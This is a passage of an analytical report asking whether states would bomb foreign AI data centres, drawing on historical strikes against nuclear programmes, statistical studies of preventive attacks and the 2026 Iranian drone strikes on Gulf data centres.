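China's share is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An older count of known computing clusters put China's share at 15 per cent, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its Chinese figures should be read as a minimum. A larger Chinese share would only increase the total share located in nuclear-armed states.

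Some hosts are also hard to classify. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact in September 2025 with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, but the two governments left it unclear whether the pact covers the use of those weapons. Malaysia belongs to a defence arrangement with Britain and three other countries, but this only commits them to consult each other if Malaysia is attacked.

The largest sites are even more concentrated than the chips. The top five by power are all American, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts only three of the sixty or so largest in China. But an earlier edition of Epoch AI's list ranked a Malaysian campus, DayOne Nusajaya, fifth, at 473 megawatts. The announced campuses would add many more exposed sites. Of the 23.6 gigawatts in the table, 11 would be in states with neither nuclear weapons nor a clear nuclear guarantee. Companies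 often announce more than they build, so the real figure may be much lower.

Developers have commercial reasons to accept the risk of attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places for data centres, largely because major projects are built fastest there. It estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than 5 per cent of its total value. If the same holds elsewhere, a company that cared only about its average return would accept roughly a one-in-twenty risk of losing the whole site to open a year sooner.

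Bostrom's warning about hosts without an effective deterrent therefore applies mainly to overseas campuses of American or Chinese companies and to the national projects of smaller powers. An attacker has less to gain from attacking either than from bombing the main sites in the United States or China. Destroying an overseas campus would leave the parent company with most of its computing capacity, which is at home. An attack might end a small country's project, but such a project is unlikely to be the closest to a breakthrough.

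## Which nuclear programmes were attacked, which were spared, and why?

There is no public record of a government bombing a foreign AI project to prevent a breakthrough, so any test of Bostrom's claim has to rely on similar cases. Nuclear programmes are the closest match. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state attacked the nuclear facilities or materials of a country that did not yet have the bomb. He also lists cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but did not go ahead. These cases are at least as useful, because they can show why governments held back.

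Nuclear and AI projects can both shift the balance of power, and both depend on a few expensive sites that a rival can find from space. Both can also look civilian. Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, was officially for research, and IAEA inspectors visited it. In the 1980s, Iraq bombed the power station that West Germany was helping Iran build at Bushehr.

The nuclear record probably overstates what bombing would achieve against AI. An AI company could keep going after losing one data centre, but the loss of one building can stop a nuclear programme, because nobody can copy enriched uranium or rent a spare enrichment plant for a few months. The record may also understate the motive for an attack, since a first bomb mostly protects its owner. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use one to annihilate their country, but outside the Second World War no attacker thought its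 target was about to dominate the world.

### Eight decisions

The table compares four attacks with four cases in which a government considered one and held back.

| Programme | Attacker and aim | What the host could do in return | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel, to destroy the Osirak reactor before it started up | Very little | Fear of an Iraqi bomb; a single, easy target |
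| Syria, 2007 | Israel, to destroy a secret reactor before it started up | Fire missiles at Israeli cities, some with chemical warheads | Fear of a Syrian bomb; a way to strike without humiliating Syria |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States, to cripple uranium enrichment | Fire hundreds of missiles, with little help from its allies | A growing uranium stockpile; Iran's recent military losses |
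| Iran, 2026 | The United States and Israel, to stop Iran making a bomb, according to Trump | Fire missiles and close the Strait of Hormuz | Uranium that had survived the first campaign, at least in part |
| China, early 1960s | The United States, to prevent or delay a first nuclear test | Attack American forces and allies in Asia | Expected military cost; doubts about success; no Soviet help |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union, to destroy nuclear sites or frighten China into talks | Use a few nuclear weapons and a very large army | Disputed; Moscow may have been bluffing |
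| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India, possibly with Israel, to destroy the Kahuta enrichment plant | Bomb Indian nuclear sites and start a war | Fear of war and of condemnation |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States, to destroy the Yongbyon complex | Shell Seoul and invade South Korea | Expected cost of a war; a negotiated freeze |

Iraq in 1981 fits Bostrom's claim well. It had no border with Israel, it was at war with Iran, and its missiles did not have the range to hit Israeli cities. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's reactor in under two minutes, and all of them returned home. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but only ten years later, during the Gulf War, and none landed near it.

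North Korea in 1994 is the best example of a deterrent working. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that the United States was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme, and its aircraft could probably have destroyed Yongbyon. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the United States repeated the Osirak raid in North Korea, "they will be coming south". American commanders reportedly expected more than half a million American and South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war. The Clinton administration settled for a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

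China in the early 1960s could not strike the United States, but it could attack American forces and allies across Asia. President Kennedy's officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China, without success. Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the expected military consequences.

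Poor intelligence was another good reason not to attack China. In August 1964 American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. China tested a uranium bomb that October. An attack planned around the analysts' estimate might well have left the uranium for that bomb untouched.

Israel's attack on Syria is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's claim, because Syria could have done Israel serious harm. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018. It kept quiet on the theory that President Assad would find it easier to do nothing if he had not been humiliated in public. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel's silence made Syria less likely to use its missiles, though it did not reduce Syria's ability to do so.

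Before the raid, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback". Israel faced a greater risk of retaliation than the United States, because Syria's missiles could hit Israel but not the United States. Israel attacked anyway because it was much more afraid of a Syrian bomb.

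Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Pakistan's nuclear site at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would quite possibly have started a war. Pakistani officials were considering an attack on Indian nuclear installations in 1984, so India risked losing its own programme. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they still exchange lists of those sites every January.

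The Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969 is the only case in the table where the host already had nuclear weapons. After the two armies fought on their border that March, Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Historians disagree about whether Moscow intended to attack. A bluff would have been meant to make China negotiate, which it agreed to do that autumn. China's small arsenal may well have deterred an attack, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from threatening one.

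Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, after threatening to do so for well over a decade. Iran's ability to retaliate had recently fallen. In the preceding year, Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets Iran relied on as a deterrent, and damaged Iran's air defences, while Iran had lost its ally Assad in Syria. That timing supports Bostrom. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium had also been growing, and the American president was willing to join in, so it is hard to say how much the weaker deterrent mattered.

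The 2026 war fits his claim less well. Iran's missile attacks of the previous June did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking again. This time Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, and data centres in the Gulf came under attack during the war. Fuhrmann had written years earlier that American officials would have to consider a possible closure of the strait before bombing Iran. They either expected to prevent it or thought it worth risking.

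### Does expected retaliation make an attack less likely?

Eight famous cases can suggest an answer but not settle it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made either more likely.

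Their own explanation was that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb. They expected three things to increase that fear: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the host country, and diverging foreign policy interests. The results supported this. All the attacks on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built the bomb or considered building it. Fuhrmann illustrates the importance of past conflict with Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was on poor terms with Israel. The two had never fought a major war, and Israel left Algeria's reactors alone.

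The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is therefore probably real, but it could be modest or very large. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same number. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the result might not hold with different data or another model.

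The finding on deterrence goes against Bostrom. The prospect of military retaliation did not stop states from attacking, and concern about international condemnation made no visible difference either. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), an earlier version of the paper, presents this as a challenge to existing arguments about deterrence and concludes that states will accept significant consequences if they think a country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

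Statistical tests found very little support for military feasibility as a general explanation, but it plainly matters in individual cases. Although Zambia might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, Fuhrmann points out that it would have struggled to destroy the relevant plants alone. Even the Soviet Union asked the United States for help when it considered attacking South Africa's enrichment plant, and Washington did not respond positively. The number of targets matters too, as Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site, while Iran had at least half a dozen. Feasibility seems to limit which states can attack, while fear seems to matter more among those that can.

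The finding that the threat of retaliation did not appear to matter is hard to reconcile with the case of North Korea, and with Fuhrmann's view that the military consequences of attacking partly explain why the United States spared both North Korea and China. One likely reason for the finding is that most of the attacks took place during wars. A host that is already fighting the attacker has usually begun to hit back as hard as it can, so a raid on its reactor adds little to the retaliation the attacker has to fear. When Iranian jets bombed Osirak in September 1980, on their way home from another raid, Iraq had invaded Iran days earlier and could no longer deter Iran by threatening war. If a data set combines many wartime decisions with a few made in peacetime, retaliation could appear not to matter even if it mattered a great deal to governments at peace.

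Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and the Syrian raid came after the period their statistics covered. No method can reveal much about peacetime deterrence from so few attacks. Their results show no deterrent effect, which is weak evidence that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter attacks, and stronger evidence that a frightened government will accept a lot of retaliation.

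The same article judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran, and because bombing scattered and possibly secret sites probably would not work. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The attack still fit the general pattern of violent conflict coming first, since Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024. The expectation that doubts about success would restrain the attackers held up less well.

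### Hosts that nobody plans to attack

An effective deterrent may not show up in the records, because a rival that expects disastrous retaliation does not draw up serious plans to attack. Suppose twenty countries have nuclear programmes that frighten a neighbour. Ten are strong enough to do that neighbour great harm in return, and ten are not. The neighbours seriously consider attacking eight of the weak countries and attack four, or half of those considered. They seriously consider attacking only two of the strong countries and attack one, which is also half.

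Across all twenty countries, a weak host had a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, compared with 10 per cent for a strong host. In the ten cases with serious plans, half the weak hosts and half the strong ones were attacked, so deterrence would appear useless to a historian who studied only those cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reduced this problem by also studying what makes states consider an attack. They could not remove it entirely because they covered only hosts without nuclear weapons, the strongest deterrent. Their result on retaliation is therefore evidence about threats of conventional war, and we can learn very little from it about how a rival would treat an AI project in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

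In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack can also be enough to prevent an investment that a rival can see. A state that has no deterrent and expects to be bombed may therefore never start a programme, so it would not appear among the cases where a programme was spared. The weak hosts that do start one are likely to be those that underestimated the danger or hoped to keep their work secret.

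Another difficulty is that states with dangerous neighbours tend to build strong armies as well as nuclear programmes. The neighbour's fear makes an attack more likely, while the army makes it less likely. If the statistics measure the fear imperfectly, the two effects can cancel out, and the army could protect the host a good deal without this showing in the data.

I would expect these problems to hide some of the effect of deterrence, but they can't explain away Syria or Iran.

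### How much time the attacks bought

In a companion study, which they summarised in 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the host's work on a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, because they often missed their targets or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for instance, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. In 1991 some Iraqi sites survived the American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed.

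The raid on the Osirak reactor is the attack that advocates most often call a success. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years, and Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with the American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter thinks the raid delayed Iraq very little, because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of the rate at which it could have made plutonium varied eightfold. The last column shows how long the reactor would have taken at each rate to make 5 kilograms, roughly the minimum for a sophisticated bomb.

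| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

All these figures leave out the chance that someone would have noticed the plutonium being made. Reiter reports that making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive uranium rods into and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

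After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the leading nuclear physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in both. Iraq switched to enriching uranium in secret, but stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins and look no further. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their new buildings.

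Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon. Reiter, however, writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability other insiders and weapons experts have questioned, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems safer to rely on.

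If she is right, Israel helped create the danger it was trying to remove. The programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to accept inspectors. Estimates collected by Reiter suggest that without the invasion, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs by about 1993 to 1995. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work the Modern War Institute article discusses, calls it the preventive war paradox when an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

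The raid on Syria's reactor was arguably more successful than the raid on Osirak, which is often cited as a success. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. But it had relied on North Korean help to build it, and from 2011 it was in a civil war, so the raid may deserve only part of the credit.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for International Security, offers a plausible hypothesis for why results differ so much. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and has officials and scientists with a strong interest in doing so. An attack may also convince its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent the next one. The brief gives Iran as an example of an advanced state that might react this way.

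A leading AI project would be at the advanced end of that scale, since its staff already know how to train large models. The host government might also respond as Saddam did, by taking over the work, hiding it and multiplying its budget. But large data centres are harder to hide than centrifuges, and they need far more electricity.

Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon since the attacks, but nobody outside the country can say with confidence how far they set it back. Early American estimates in 2025 ranged from a few months, in a leaked preliminary assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then operating. Yet Washington was at war again within a year and gave the prospect of an Iranian bomb as its reason,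 which suggests that it did not think the first campaign had solved the problem.

The attacks also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). They have since returned only to the Bushehr power station. The agency has lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, as well as the uranium that is close to weapons grade.

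The newspaper also reported that no talks on limiting the programme had begun since the 2026 war started, and on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need an agreement to end the war. The attacks have delayed the programme, but the attackers now know less about what Iran is doing in the meantime.

Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025 and claimed responsibility at once, which it had not done after earlier killings. In work published on a Georgia Tech website, researchers compiled cases of states targeting nuclear scientists since the Second World War and found that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make the host country want a bomb more. AI researchers are probably no easier to eliminate as a group, because there are many of them and they publish and change employers.

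### The law, and what condemnation cost Israel

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or with the Security Council's authority. Many international lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but few would extend this to a danger still years away. A UN panel took the same view in 2004 and advised states that feared a more distant threat to bring their evidence to the Security Council. A country that bombed a foreign data centre in peacetime because of what a model might later make possible would therefore have a very weak legal case.

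Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations because of the radiation they could release. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. It contains no equivalent rule for data centres, which have only the general protection that the law of war gives civilian property.

Israel defended the Osirak raid as self-defence. Twelve days later, on 19 June 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also urged Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The United States voted in favour once it was clear that the resolution would contain no sanctions.

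Israel paid no compensation for the raid and did not open Dimona to inspectors. The United States held back deliveries of fighter aircraft only until August. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, and in 1982 its members voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which led the American delegation to walk out. Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the raid, narrowly won an election three weeks after it. He had met President Sadat of Egypt three days before the raid without telling him about it, but the peace treaty between their countries survived. In 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm".

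The Syrian raid drew even less criticism, and some observers concluded that other governments secretly welcomed it. Syria had also made condemnation harder by denying that the target was a reactor. In September 2026, after the attacks on Iran, the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations. It was Iran's first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

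Condemnation has therefore done Israel little harm, but the United States protected it in the Security Council. India, which worried in the 1980s that "the international community would condemn us", might have suffered more. So might an attacker that depended on countries friendly to the host for trade or chips.

The attacks that have worked best are also the hardest to justify legally. Kreps and Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks and found that the successful ones came well before the nuclear threat was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest claim to self-defence.

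## What do the 2026 attacks on data centres show?

All the known attacks on data centres in 2026 took place during an open war, which the United States and Israel began by attacking Iran on 28 February. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, calls the Iranian strikes unprecedented, and perhaps the first attack on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict. None of the buildings housed a leading AI project. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are than of what a government would do if a foreign AI project were close to a breakthrough.

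### From the first drones to the ceasefire

The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel, and at Jordan, Iraq and the Gulf states that host American forces, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. On 1 March its Shahed-136 drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A drone then landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran may have aimed that drone at the data centre or at something else.

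Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, claimed responsibility. It said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", as Hickey, Glick and colleagues report in *In the Line of Fire* (2026).

AWS divides each cloud region into several "availability zones" with separate power and cooling, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In the UAE, even customers who had spread their systems across two zones could lose both.

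Iran then threatened many more sites. About ten days after the strikes, its Tasnim news agency warned American technology companies, according to the digital rights group SMEX. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Oracle, according to the Asia Society. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that the list included the Emirati company G42, and that a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* reports a hit on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Reuters did not include it in its later account of the damage.

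On 3 April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, the campus near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. President Trump had been threatening to bomb Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. An IRGC spokesman replied in a video that Iran would retaliate against US-linked energy and communications sites across the region if its power infrastructure were attacked. According to Tech Newsday's *Iran threatens AI data centres amid escalating infrastructure conflict*, the video zoomed in on what looked like empty desert, then overlaid an image of a large data centre. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google".

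Two days later, an air strike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading engineering school. Iran's Fars news agency said the strike happened on the evening of 5 April. Sharif University of Technology (2026) said it happened in the early hours of 6 April and blamed the United States and Israel. The Asia Society also lists a US-Israeli strike on the digital security centre of Iran's Sepah Bank.

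Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat*, published on 9 April 2026, mentions a recent ceasefire. According to International Business Times UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, a fuller agreement followed in June but soon collapsed, and American forces have occasionally struck Iranian targets since.

### Threats since September

Iran has kept data centres on its list of targets. On 18 October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, announced that a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming. He told governments, funds and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions or killing children", in the translation from AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*. He said anyone who helped such companies would "face our enforcement". The Persian-language site Gooya News noted that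 he did not name any companies or explain what the enforcement would be.

On 26 November Iran's Mehr news agency released an AI-generated video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft (The Daily Jagran, *Iran Threatens US-Linked AI Hubs In Middle East*, 2026). Four days later Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack the data centres American companies were building in the region if the United States resumed the war. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026), predicting a crisis worse than that of 1929.

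Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for this, and that the United States will probably have about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030. These doubts are reasonable, because although destroying the Gulf sites would cost American companies and their investors a great deal of money, most of the companies' computing power is in the United States, out of range of Iran's missiles.

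### What the damage has cost so far

More than six months after the first strikes, AWS's facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 130 computing services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored five in each place, or less than 4 per cent. The fires did some of the damage, and the water used to put them out did more.

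In September AWS said it had no options left for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE. An Iranian account, AhlulBayt News Agency's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, goes further and claims that all three AWS data centres in Bahrain were lost.

The slow recovery supports the earlier estimates that replacing a large data centre would take a year or more. But many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. Banking and delivery apps failed at first, but AWS then helped clients move their data to Europe, the United States and elsewhere. The UAE has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, but it let some of them send it abroad. An AI developer with computers in several countries could do much the same if it had copies of its models elsewhere.

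The attacks have also changed plans for the largest AI site in the Gulf. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people, describes a redesign of the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. The UAE now expects to build a network of data centres across the country instead of one site of 26 square kilometres. Some of the centres would be underground, and the plan includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how much it would add to the cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

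Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, will go ahead on the original site with some extra protection. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. G42's data-centre division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work there "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

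OpenAI's part in the campus is less certain. It had planned to take a fifth of the capacity, but by September it had not signed a lease, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress". The war may not be the only reason the lease was unsigned, as the companies may have been arguing about price. The Iranian claim that the whole project is on hold is wrong, since construction has continued.

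The attacks have made it more expensive to build AI data centres in the Gulf, but most other investment has continued so far. EnterpriseAM found no broad stoppages among the major AI building projects under way there, which it puts at more than $100 billion, though insurance costs have risen sharply. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Tahir Gok, a consultant on Middle Eastern data centres, said several developers' boards had become more cautious about committing additional money.

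### What Iran wanted from the attacks

Iran officially said it attacked the AWS sites because they helped its enemies fight. Amazon does sell cloud services to the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for intelligence assessments and for identifying targets during the war. When the military uses Claude, the model usually runs on a secure AWS cloud for secret government data, according to Georgia Tech.

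But nobody has shown that the military used the buildings Iran hit. American rules require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security thought the Gulf sites were more likely to have helped run AI tools than to have stored data, because a nearby computer responds faster, but it had no evidence that they did either. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was also unknown whether the strikes had hindered any military operation. Responsible Statecraft writes as if the same cloud served Gulf banks and processed targeting data. Amazon as a company does both, but its data centres in the Gulf may well not have.

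Economic pressure explains the choice of targets better. Rezaei's threat in November was openly economic. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran also fired at its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and hitting tourist attractions does not weaken an enemy's air force. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sees the strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by unconventional means. Iran could hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air-defence missiles, and make the war expensive for everyone.

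Little evidence suggests that Iran wanted to stop the United States or the UAE from developing more capable AI. The AWS sites mainly ran ordinary services for businesses. Ghalibaf's demand that the region stop supplying AI companies is the closest thing to evidence of this aim, because meeting it would keep data centres from being built. But he objected to companies helping to attack Iran, and did not mention how powerful their AI might become.

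Iran had no realistic way to acquire what it attacked. American sanctions and export controls prevented it from buying advanced chips openly, and sending troops across the Gulf to seize them would have been impractical. It might have stolen data from the sites over the internet, but that would not have served its aim of making the war more expensive. Iran therefore did not face the choice between acquiring and destroying that Bostrom's "instead" implies.

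Iran was also the weaker side in the war. It is a larger military power than the UAE, but it struck the data centres as part of its response to the United States, which it could not match in the air or at sea. A state in that position has good reason to look for expensive targets that are hard to defend. The Wall Street Journal reports an estimate that AI data-centre capacity costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including the servers. At that price, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be worth about $10 billion, while a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars.

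In Bostrom's account, a state attacks a project because of what it may become. Iran threatened Stargate UAE to deter the United States from bombing Iranian power plants, and the threat relied on the value the site already had to other people. The ceasefire came within days, but Trump had many other reasons to agree to one, so it's impossible to tell whether the threat helped.

### How war weakened the hosts' deterrents

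By 1 March, the UAE and the United States had little left to threaten Iran with. American aircraft were already bombing Iran and would keep doing so whether or not it hit a data centre.

Suppose the strong host in the worked example is already at war with the attacker and is inflicting 180 of the 200 in damage it can do. It can add only 20 more, so the attacker's expected loss from an open attack falls from 63 to 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9. That is less than the loss of 15 the attack would prevent, so the attacker now does better by attacking, even though the host is as strong as before.

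Iran was in a similar position as a host. By the time of the strike on Sharif, it had been firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf for five weeks. It could still have escalated, for instance by attacking Stargate UAE as it had threatened, but the United States and Israel had already accepted most of the harm it could do to them. Iran had also made that threat in response to possible attacks on its power plants, and had made no similar threat about attacks on its data centres.

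### Why Sharif was a target

The attack on Sharif most resembles Bostrom's scenario, because two much stronger states apparently destroyed part of a weaker country's AI programme, but their motive is in doubt.

Iranian media describe the data centre as the core of a national AI platform. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* reports that the government announced it had brought all domestic AI projects onto the platform, which it then unveiled in early 2025. Sharif University's president, Masoud Tajrishi, told Al Jazeera that the centre had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of Iranian companies. He said that sanctions had kept Iran from getting the technology abroad, so the university had developed its own.

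Tajrishi believed that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology", according to the translation in Briefly's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. If he is right, this was an attack of the kind Bostrom described. But he inferred the motive from the choice of building, and his university had just been bombed.

Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. Israel did claim a strike on another Tehran university a week earlier. Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026) quotes the Israeli army as saying that the IRGC ran that university and used it for advanced weapons research. Israel had also said it would attack alleged military sites inside Iranian academic institutions.

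Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports, citing Israeli officials, that the attack targeted facilities connected to military research and may have been meant to hit AI computers associated with defence work. Israel has published no detailed evidence for this, but it isn't implausible. The United States, the European Union and Britain had all sanctioned Sharif over alleged military or nuclear work, and an Iranian student newsletter said the part of the campus that was hit had been used for drone research. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist critical of the Iranian government, thought the university probably did have military uses, but added that in Iran "everything has a dual-use function".

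The wider bombing also suggests that AI was not the main concern. The strikes hit at least thirty universities and research institutions, including the Pasteur Institute, a laser laboratory and a laboratory that developed satellites. An attacker that mainly feared Iranian AI would have had little reason to bomb a laser laboratory. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), from Iranian state television, puts the total losses at about $1.9 billion. Sharif put its own losses at about $53 million, less than 3 per cent of that total.

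Sharif was also very far from the frontier. Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, cost about 600 times as much as everything Sharif says it lost in the war. The United States and Israel can hardly have feared that a university computing centre would soon give Iran a decisive strategic advantage. They might still have wanted to keep Iran from using AI to guide drones or choose targets. That would be a reason to destroy the computers, but a much less important one than Bostrom had in mind.

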